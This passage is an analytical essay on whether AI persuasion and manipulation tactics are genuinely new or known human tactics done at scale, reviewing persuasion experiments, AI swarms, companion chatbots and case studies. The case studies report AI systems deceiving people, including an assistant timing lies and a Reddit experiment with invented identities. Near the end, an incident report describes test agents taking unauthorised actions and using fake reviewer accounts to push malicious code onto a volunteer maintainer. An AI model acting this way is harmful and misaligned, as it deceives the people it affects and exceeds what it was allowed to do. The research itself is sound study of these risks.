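*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this reasoning to explain the failures with images. Its test checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, so an unusually high likelihood counts against the input, as does an unusually low one. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) still describes likelihood as a poor guide for images with many dimensions, and suggests reducing the number of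 dimensions as a safeguard.

These experiments used images, and language models may not fail in the same way, but one could imagine a conversational equivalent. A system might discover that repeating "I understand, and I'm here for you" at certain moments weakens people's judgement in a way no human has exploited. Because the sentence is short, bland and highly probable, the messages would look ordinary on a score based on wording.

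The human baseline can also contain AI behaviour. Recent web text probably includes a good deal of chatbot output, so a language model trained on it may rate a chatbot's habits as human. Suppose that people use a tactic in 1 of 10,000 cases and chatbots use it in 1 of 10. If 5% of the baseline's examples come from chatbots, its estimate rises to about 1 in 200, and the surprisal falls from 13.3 bits to 7.6. Training on human preferences can distort the baseline in the other direction, because a model trained never to threaten anyone may rate threats as less human than they are.

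Removing machine-written examples from a human baseline isn't always enough, because people learn from machines. Shin and colleagues found that after AlphaGo's victory, professional Go players departed from past games sooner in a game than the previous trend predicted. This was true even when their new moves differed from the ones an AI program recommended. A baseline made up only of human games from 2021 would still reflect the influence of AI.

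Finally, a rare move may be a bad one. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a professional Go game that departed from all earlier recorded games scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on Shin and colleagues' index of decision quality. After AlphaGo, the gap shrank to about 0.09.

A garbled message may be improbable, but it isn't a tactic, because nobody could use it repeatedly. Analysts can therefore check whether the system makes the same move again in similar situations. They should also measure how well a move works separately from how unusual it is, because a tactic can be new even if it fails.

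### Scoring tactics and calibrating on experts

Analysts can reduce several of these problems by scoring records of tactics instead of raw text. They would start with human transcripts from before the end of 2022 that cover the same kinds of task the AI system performed. These transcripts should include skilled salespeople, negotiators and, where court records allow, fraudsters, because an expert human manipulator might look inhuman when compared only with ordinary members of the public.

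Labellers who don't know the source of a transcript then turn each one into a series of records, with the target's starting state, the tactic and its place in the sequence. Wording is left out, and speed and volume stay in their own field. The analysts use the human records to estimate the probability of each tactic in each situation. A simple estimate is:

$$p_H(a \mid x) = \frac{n_{a,x} + \alpha}{N_x + \alpha K}$$

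Here *N<sub>x</sub>* is the number of human cases of situation *x*, *n<sub>a,x</sub>* is the number in which the person used tactic *a*, and *K* is the number of labels available. The small constant *α* prevents tactics that nobody used from getting a probability of zero.

This formula shows how much data the method needs. With 41 labels, an *α* of 0.5 and 400 human cases of a situation, a tactic that never occurred in those cases gets a surprisal of 9.7 bits, the highest possible score. To reach the 13.3 bits of move 37, analysts would need nearly 5,000 human cases of the same situation. They could also reach it by choosing a smaller *α*, but the extra bits would come from their own assumption.

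Before scoring the AI system, the analysts test the model on transcripts from human experts who were left out of its training data. They should exclude all of each expert's transcripts, since a model trained on some of a negotiator's conversations may reflect that negotiator's habits. Tactics that the model gives a 5% probability should appear about 5% of the time in these transcripts.

A model may mistakenly give a low probability to a move that a human would be likely to make. The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) sometimes left the expert's actual move out of its top 40 choices, although the researchers thought another expert would almost always guess it within 40 attempts. The network was also less accurate in the middle of the game than at the beginning or end. Conversations may also have stages that are harder to predict, so analysts should compare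 AI moves with human experts' moves from the same stage.

The held-out experts' scores also provide a threshold. Suppose that 10 of their 1,000 moves score above 8 bits, while 60 of the AI system's 1,000 moves do. Human experts would have made about 10 such moves, so the other 50 or so need an explanation. The analysts can then use PMI to see whether the unusual scores come from single tactics or from pairings, and send both kinds back to the panel that searches for precedents. If the panel finds a precedent, the tactic or pairing is known, whatever its score. The analysts should also look at conversations with unusually low scores, because humans rarely make the most predictable move every time, just as a coin biased towards heads rarely lands heads 100 times in a row.

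This design is a proposal, and its weakest point is the "unlisted" label. The model has no other information about unlisted tactics, so they all share one probability. If a Good-Turing estimate puts that probability at 0.7%, each of them scores about 7.2 bits. A doorstep trick that no researcher had written down would get the same score as a tactic that no person had ever used, and analysts would have to check the experts' descriptions to tell them apart.

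## Testing whether speed, volume or tailoring explains the advantage

An AI system that persuades people better than humans do may be using a better tactic, or it may just write faster, write more or know more about each person. Labels, precedents and surprisal scores can't separate these explanations, because they describe only the tactic. Researchers can separate them with an experiment in which AI and human persuaders write at the same speed, write the same amount and have the same information about each person.

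### Two ways to equalise resources

One way is to give the AI human limits, for instance by making it write short messages and wait before sending them. Researchers then measure how far three kinds of persuader move people's opinions: the unrestricted AI (*A*), the restricted AI (*A<sub>lim</sub>*) and humans (*H*). The AI's lead over humans splits into two parts:

$$A - H = (A - A_{\text{lim}}) + (A_{\text{lim}} - H)$$

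The AI's advantage can be divided into what it loses when it has to work at human speed and volume, and what remains. A new tactic would normally show up in what remains, along with any ordinary difference in skill.

The other way is to give humans the AI's resources. Nobody can type 300 words in a second, but ten debaters with a library of prepared arguments could come much closer to that speed than one debater writing from scratch. The two methods can give different results, because good debaters might be much more persuasive with extra words, while an AI that relies on long messages might be unpersuasive with short ones.

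Tailoring needs a separate comparison, between the same AI with and without information about the person.

### AI against trained human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried the first method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, running four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The experiments measured open persuasion about policy and charity, not manipulation, although the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

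In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI models, which were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, were more persuasive than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
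|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better from major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
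| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. They became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1 when measured within each experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

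This result is some evidence that the AI was not using a new tactic. If it had been winning with an unknown trick, debaters who saw its replies should have been able to copy it, much as professional Go players changed their openings after AlphaGo. But eight hours is a short time to learn a new skill, and some tactics are hard to imitate even when they are easy to see.

The researchers then restricted the AI to the message length and speed of the debaters. Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers corrected the instructed length each day:

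$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *Ē* is the debaters' average length, *M̄<sub>t</sub>* is the model's average so far, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the conversations already collected, and *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the new instructed length. If the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 words halfway through, the instructed length drops to 45. This equalises only the average, so the AI could still write an occasional long message.

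| | AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before each message | Less than 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Lead over coached debaters (points) | 4.1 | 0.0 | – |

(Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words per message. The 4.6 claims follow from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

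Under these limits, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). In the equation, the restrictions account for the whole lead, with no measurable remainder.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI is more persuasive than humans because it packs more information into each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The effects of the restrictions on the AI also fit this explanation. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 6.8.

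Piling up claims is an old human tactic. In an unfair version that debaters call the Gish gallop, a speaker makes more weak points than an opponent has time to answer. An AI that did this at 294 words per message would be carrying out a known tactic at a superhuman level.

The AI might also be manipulating people if its many claims worked by leaving them no time to think. A follow-up survey provides indirect evidence against this. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had worked this way, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero). The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

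### What a tie can't prove

The experiment gave new tactics little chance to appear. In the policy experiments, the researchers told every AI to persuade people with facts and evidence, because earlier work had found this strategy most effective. The tie therefore shows that throughput is enough to explain an AI's lead when it uses a known strategy. An AI free to choose its own methods, or trained for months on people's reactions, might keep a lead even at human speed.

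The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters despite making about 2.6 times as many claims, so equal results don't mean equal tactics. Tripling the AI's claims from 12 to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, and each proportional increase had the same value, making 12 claims instead of 4.6 should have gained the restricted AI about 3.6 points. The debaters must have made up this difference in another way, perhaps with better-chosen claims. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the restricted AI, humans came out 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so any unexplained advantage in this experiment belonged to the humans.

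A third problem is that the word limit might have disabled a new tactic as well as removing the extra volume. For example, a tactic that relies on telling a story so long and absorbing that the reader stops checking it might not work at all at 55 words per message. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the AI's advantage had come only from volume.

Limiting an AI's output is likely to make it somewhat less persuasive, whatever tactic it uses. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes that prompting a model to write less can make its output less persuasive. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer messages were more persuasive when AI agents argued with one another, though very long ones could dilute the effect. In the debaters' experiment, participants also rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one.

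Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, they can't tell which one mattered. A larger experiment could change one thing at a time.

| Persuader | What it isolates | What it would mean if the AI's full lead remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes long messages at human typing speed | Speed | The AI doesn't need to be fast |
| AI that writes long messages with as few claims as a debater | Amount of information | Something other than the number of claims is persuading people |
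| AI that splits its usual text into short messages over several days | Pace, with total length unchanged | The tactic doesn't depend on one intense session |
| Team of humans who can paste from a library of prepared arguments | Human volume | The AI has an advantage that volume can't give to people |

The last row is the second method of equalising resources, which the coaching didn't test. The debaters learned what the AI would write, but they still had to type their own replies. The platform didn't let them paste text or type while they waited for an answer.

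The AI's largest lead has had no test of this kind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The effect on a new donation decision was undetectable about four and a half months later.)

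The donation experiment did not include a restricted AI, so nobody knows how much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from throughput. The researchers told the AI to rely on one strategy, giving facts about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated it above the canvassers on six other techniques, including getting them to agree in small steps. Participants may have given high ratings to whoever had convinced them. Experts could check this by labelling the transcripts, but the researchers have released only 24 example conversations from the whole project because the rest often contain personal data.

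Speed and volume also seem to explain less of the AI advantage in a study of deception. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders and quiz takers both earned money for doing well. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.7% of the time and human persuaders 35.4% of the time.

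Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, but when Liu and colleagues analysed word count together with four features of style, only the use of words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for a significant part of Claude's overall lead. Sounding certain is a familiar human tactic. The result is only a correlation, since nobody gave Claude a word limit. In the debaters' experiment, the AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did, so the two studies point to different explanations, and only the quiz involved deliberate deception. An equal-resources experiment on manipulation would have to be run separately, with safeguards for participants.

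### What personal information adds

Of the forms of superhuman execution, tailoring worries many people most, because an AI can adjust its message to each person it talks to. The largest test so far, again of open persuasion, found that tailoring had a small effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK.

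The researchers personalised the AI's replies in three ways. In some conversations, the prompt included the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they used a model trained on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply using all this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

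Changing the strategy made a bigger difference. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the other person's values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing experiences) did worse than the basic prompt.

The 0.43 points measure only what personal data added to the AI's persuasiveness in conversation. Even without that data, the AI could tailor its arguments, because it had an average of seven turns to find out what the person thought and answer their objections. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Both tailoring and the extra text may have contributed to that gain.

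Other studies have found larger benefits from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages were significantly more influential than generic ones. The paper cites these studies as proof that language models surpass human persuaders, but comparing one kind of AI message with another can't show that. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI persuasion that adapts to people's bodily signals without telling them, mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also notes that other large studies found little benefit from targeting compared with a strong generic prompt.

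That last detail may explain much of the disagreement, because tailoring can add little to a generic message that already contains the best available arguments. Researchers will also overstate the benefit of tailoring if they compare well-matched messages only with mismatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of the studies, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. If a generic appeal raises £10, a well-matched one £11 and a mismatched one £7, the well-matched appeal raises £4 more than the mismatched one, but tailoring added only £1 to what the generic appeal would have raised.

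The evidence on tailoring is also thinner than the public debate might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use one message for everybody. The personal data used in tailoring experiments, such as age, party or opinions, may also be of little use to a manipulator. Knowing that someone is 54 and votes Conservative doesn't reveal what they feel guilty about, which their sister probably knows. An AI that has read years of their private messages might know too, but the large political study didn't test anything like that.

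A close relative can tailor a guilt trip better than most AI systems can today, but no person could do it for a million strangers at once. Researchers should therefore separately record how closely each message is tailored to its target and how many people receive tailored messages.

### Better replies or just more of them?

Picking the most persuasive reply could produce a new tactic without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one.

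With two open Llama models, this added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 and raised the number of claims per conversation by 1.15. With commercial models, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. The researchers see the extra claims as part of a general pattern in which more information means more persuasion.

The claims can't explain much of the gain in the Llama models, though. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 additional claims would account for about 0.35 points, leaving nearly 2 points unexplained. This estimate is rough, because a rate calculated across prompts may not apply to the reward model. But these conversations would be a good place for expert labellers to look for unfamiliar tactics.

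Choosing the best of 12 replies would probably produce better versions of familiar tactics rather than new ones. It can make any particular tactic at most 12 times as common, so one that the model would use once in 10,000 attempts would still appear in no more than about 12 of 10,000 turns. Training that changes the model itself has no such limit. A fair comparison would also let human persuaders write 12 drafts and choose the best, which few people have time to do in a live conversation.

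### When more of the same becomes something else

Sending a message to a thousand people instead of one usually changes how much harm it can do, but not what kind of tactic it is. Sometimes, however, the volume makes the tactic work in a new way.

A coordinated fake crowd is the clearest example. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal while keeping their own identities and memories, varying their tone and adapting to people's replies. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same content on a schedule. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) draws on this work and argues that the danger comes from the appearance of agreement as well as the volume of false content.

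The appearance of agreement is powerful because independent opinions add up. Imagine a reader who can't decide between two answers and believes that any stranger has a 60% chance of being right. One stranger's opinion should make the reader 60% confident. If ten independent strangers agree, the odds in favour of their answer become:

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

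The reader should now be about 98% confident. But if one operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement deserves no more weight than a single opinion. Readers wouldn't mistake one account that posted the same view ten times for ten independent people. The crowd therefore works through social proof, which the single account can't use.

Experiments with openly artificial crowds give mixed results. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI agent to a conversation between a person and an AI persuader. People's attitudes changed more when the second agent appeared to be persuaded, and less when it held out. But *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that people in one study treated several AI agents as mere tools and didn't see their agreement as a sign of reliability. A fake crowd may need to pass as human to have its full effect, and it would then count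 as manipulation under any definition that includes deceiving the target.

Faking a crowd is an old tactic. Theatres once paid people to applaud, and companies have long paid for fake reviews. The "big store" that Maurer described in *The Big Con* was a sham betting shop in which almost everyone except the victim was an accomplice. Each accomplice could hold a conversation, remember the victim and adapt to what he said. Human staff also ran a fake crowd on Twitter for Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, though with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI accounts can surround each of a million people with a fake crowd, far more than any gang could, but it influences each victim in the same way.

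Swarms might also lead to new tactics by trying so many things. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour on live users. A salesperson who tests ten new lines a week for 40 years tests 20,800, and an AI system testing a thousand an hour would match that in less than a day. If one of those lines worked in a way that no human had discovered, the line itself would be a new tactic, regardless of how quickly the system found it. Analysts could test this by giving the line to a human salesperson.

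The same question applies to time spent with a companion chatbot, which can talk to someone every day for years. The hundredth conversation may influence them differently from the first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how much it tried to build a relationship. A manipulator could exploit the results, though building a relationship is not necessarily manipulation.

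In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a relationship-seeking model felt sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. The sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. An experiment with only one session would have shown that people enjoyed the model, but not that they came to miss it more while enjoying it less.

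Doing more of something didn't always strengthen its effect, either. People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, and letting the model remember earlier chats made no difference to how much they liked it. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, repetition made the AI less persuasive. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly 1 point with each question, apparently because people learned that it sometimes misled them.

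A month of short daily conversations is well within human ability. Romance fraudsters keep up this kind of contact for months, and they too depend on attachment that outlasts the first excitement. The effects of years with an AI companion remain unknown. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) ran for 21 days and notes that earlier trials lasted three to five weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 110 companion users and found that by the third week, their perceptions of an unfamiliar chatbot had moved close to their perceptions of their own companion, so some of the change may happen early.

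### A rule for deciding

These cases suggest that scale creates a new kind of tactic only if the large version uses a mechanism, or a way of reaching one, that the small version doesn't, and if no person or organised group is known to have done the same.

Researchers can check the first condition by removing the suspected mechanism while keeping the quantity the same. For a fake crowd, they could show two groups the same hundred posts and tell one group that a single operator wrote them all. If the posts persuade that group no more than one post would, the effect depended on apparent independence. If the effect hardly changes, repetition or the arguments probably explain it. For a companion, they could compare thirty daily conversations with the same character to thirty with a different character each day, since only the first lets users grow attached to one character.

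A sudden jump in the effect isn't enough to show that a tactic is new. Someone who needs five good reasons to switch banks will stay after hearing four and switch after the fifth, even though the fifth works in the same way as the others. A smooth curve can also hide a change in what causes the effect, as it might if enjoyment faded at the same rate as attachment grew.

The second condition requires a comparison with organisations as well as individuals, because a hundred accomplices can pose as a hundred strangers when one person can't. If enough clerks could have carried out the tactic and the only obstacle was the cost of hiring them, the AI's advantage is one of execution. The comparison is harder when coordination has to be faster than people can manage, for example if a thousand accounts must all react to a reader's hesitation within a second. Analysts would then need to slow the accounts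 down and see whether the effect survives.

A tactic that meets only the first condition has changed from one known tactic into another, as when a single sales pitch becomes a fake crowd. A tactic that meets neither is the same tactic with more resources. If nobody has tested the mechanism, as with companionship that lasts for years, the tactic should stay unclassified.

The answer, like any judgment about novelty, depends on how broadly analysts describe the mechanism. They should therefore write down their description before the experiment, in enough detail to be able to remove the mechanism.

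## Applying the tests to real cases

Nobody has yet tested a real case with the full procedure of blind labelling, precedent search, surprisal scores and equal-resource experiments, but published descriptions are often detailed enough for a provisional verdict. Each verdict below is about the steps of the tactic, and the mechanism is checked separately. The reference repertoire is human practice documented before the end of 2022. Confidence is high if a documented precedent clearly has the same steps and mechanism, moderate if part of the match is uncertain, and low if the evidence could easily support another verdict.

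A test that classified every tactic as known would be useless. The first cases are therefore the ones most likely to contain something new, because the program found its tactics by optimisation instead of by imitating human text.

### Steering people in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. For each task, they fitted a small neural network to records of human play to predict a player's next choice. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this simulated player, because training against real people would have taken too long. The adversary never saw human text or examples of manipulation.

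In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when their choice earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer a target square but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

Simulations show how the adversary could do this. It rewarded the target square several times in a row and then only occasionally, which kept the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. It assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary placed the other square's reward on the next turn.

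Each of these moves has a human precedent. Slot machines also keep people playing with occasional rewards. On 11 September 2001 Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, suggested in an email that it was a good day to bury bad news. She was proposing to publish news the government had to release while the public was distracted, much as the adversary used up its quota of rewards.

The schedule as a whole has no obvious precedent, because it changed from turn to turn with each player's history. It also depended on how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. Against the simulated human player, that adversary achieved a 58.1% target share, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human behaviour.

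The tactic works through learning from rewards, which animal trainers have always used, so only the schedule was new. The tactic is therefore a recombination, probably with superhuman tailoring. Confidence is moderate because the schedule may lack a precedent only because nobody needed one. Few people outside a laboratory have ever had to distribute exactly 25 rewards to each of two options.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake, but spread them out enough to avoid making people more cautious.

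Timeshare salespeople similarly exploit fading attention by keeping a couple in a presentation for hours before producing the contract. The adversary in this task didn't react to individual players, so a person could have printed out one of its sequences and followed it by hand. This counts as a known tactic within human range. Tiredness is the likely mechanism, but the experiment didn't test it directly, so confidence is moderate.

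The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units of money and could entrust any amount of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. When the adversary's goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, including up to 75% on very small investments. It then cut repayments sharply and gave back nothing in the last round.

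Con artists have used early repayment to build trust for at least a century. Maurer's *The Big Con* describes a standard stage called the convincer, in which the gang lets the victim win some money so that he will come back with more. The program used the same mechanism and steps, though it had no information about con artists. The tactic is therefore known, and a person could easily carry it out because it involves only ten decisions. Confidence in this classification is high.

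### An assistant that chooses when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler form of attack. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After a discussion, each player divided points among the team members, including the assistant, according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points given to correct answers.

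For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score, and its only decision in each round was whether to lie. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the player who had been most accurate so far.

The researchers built two versions of the attacker. One used a cognitive model, adapted from earlier research, in which a person's trust in a teammate depends on the teammate's past successes and failures. On average, before the researchers rescale it so that each player's trust adds up to 1, that trust is:

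$$\bar{t} = \frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

Here *n<sub>s</sub>* and *n<sub>f</sub>* are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>f</sub>* are the weights that people give them. If both weights are 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 0.67. One more wrong answer reduces this to 8/13, or 0.62. The attacker has to decide whether the damage from a lie is worth this loss of trust.

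The second version replaced the formula with a small neural network fitted to data from the game. It lowered the teams' scores significantly (p < 0.01), and by more than the version with the cognitive model did (p < 0.05). The effect of the cognitive-model version was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The two attackers also planned different distances ahead and pursued slightly different goals, and each faced only 12 or 13 teams, so the experiment doesn't show that the neural network discovered a weakness psychologists had missed. Because no team faced an assistant that lied at random, the experiment also can't show how much of the damage came from well-timed lies and how much came from having a less accurate assistant.

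Spies have long mixed truth with lies in this way. During the Second World War, the double agent Juan Pujol, known as Garbo, kept the trust of his German handlers by sending them some accurate information. In June 1944 he used that trust to persuade them that the Normandy landings were a diversion. The trivia game used the same mechanism, and only its schedule of lies was new.

The neural network's main information was who had been right in the past five rounds, which an attentive person could remember. The tactic is therefore a known one, probably within human range. Confidence is moderate because nobody compared the program with a human liar.

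### A bet that professionals avoided

In 2019 the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professional players at six-player poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. Like AlphaGo's move 37, some of its play went against expert habits. It often made a "donk bet", which means calling another player's bet at the end of one round and then opening the betting in the next.

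The name "donk bet" comes from "donkey", poker slang for a bad player. Professionals thought the bet was usually a mistake, and Pluribus made it far more often than they did. Amateurs had been using it for years, which is how it got its name, but the tactic might look new if the reference repertoire contained only the habits of experts.

Pluribus was better than the amateurs at choosing when to make the bet. If a player makes it only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold. Pluribus made it with a mix of strong and weak hands, so the bet revealed little about its cards, and no person can calculate that mix at the table. It didn't adapt to the habits of particular opponents. Its bluffs relied on opponents being unable to see its cards, and a computer opponent couldn't have seen them either.

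The new schedule improved a familiar bet without changing its mechanism, so this is a known tactic with superhuman execution. Confidence in this verdict is high, although poker is a limited example of manipulation because everyone at the table has agreed to be deceived.

### Pictures altered by a machine

The best candidate for a tactic that is new in kind comes from research on vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes how researchers used machine learning models to alter pictures in ways that can make an image-recognition system mistake one kind of object for another. The alterations also influenced how people classified the pictures, though far less than they influenced machines.

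The nearest human precedent may be subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have increased popcorn sales by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice, though he later admitted that the study was a gimmick. He used words that viewers could have read at a slower speed, whereas the altered pictures contain no hidden message.

Visual recognition is an old mechanism, but there is no obvious record of a person influencing it by calculating tiny changes across a whole picture. Making such a picture by hand would be impractical, although anyone could show it once a computer had made it. The tactic therefore provisionally counts as new in kind, with superhuman execution.

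Confidence is low because the researchers didn't test whether the effect has any practical use. Changing how someone classifies a picture is very different from changing what they buy or whom they trust. A precedent might also exist in camouflage or painting, where people have exploited quirks of human vision for centuries.

### Invented lives on Reddit

Language models are first trained on human text, so their tactics are more likely to be familiar. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had run a secret experiment there. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

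For some comments, another language model first guessed the reader's age, gender and political views from their earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as comments by ordinary users. After a public outcry, they decided not to publish the study, so the result never went through peer review.

The invented histories were manipulation because they deceived readers about who was speaking and what that person had lived through, even if some of the comments contained good arguments. Such stories can be persuasive because it feels rude to question a stranger's account of their trauma.

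People have often invented lives online for the same reason. In 2011 many readers followed *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog supposedly by a young lesbian in Syria, until they learned that Tom MacMaster, an American man studying in Edinburgh, was writing it. Romance fraudsters also read a target's old posts before deciding who to pretend to be.

The comments averaged roughly 15 a day, which a small team of people could have written. This makes the case a known tactic within human range, at least for an organised group. The claimed success rate doesn't change this, because it came from a comparison with ordinary users, not with a team of skilled writers given the same information and freedom to lie. Confidence is high for the invented histories, but nobody outside the project has published a full analysis of the other comments.

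### A fake reviewer on GitHub

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that some of its test agents had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Seventeen of these involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

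In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report, one account posed as an independent reviewer. The agent planned to delay that account's comment by a few minutes so that it wouldn't look coordinated.

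The attempt failed. SC Media reports that an outsider recognised the malicious code and warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used its second account to try to discredit him.

The campaign against XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, is a close human precedent. Someone calling himself Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) concludes that he was apparently trying to build trust. It also describes how a second persona pressured the maintainer, who had said that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer and hid a backdoor in the software. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) calls the campaign "incredibly sophisticated".

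| | XZ Utils campaign | AISI's agent |
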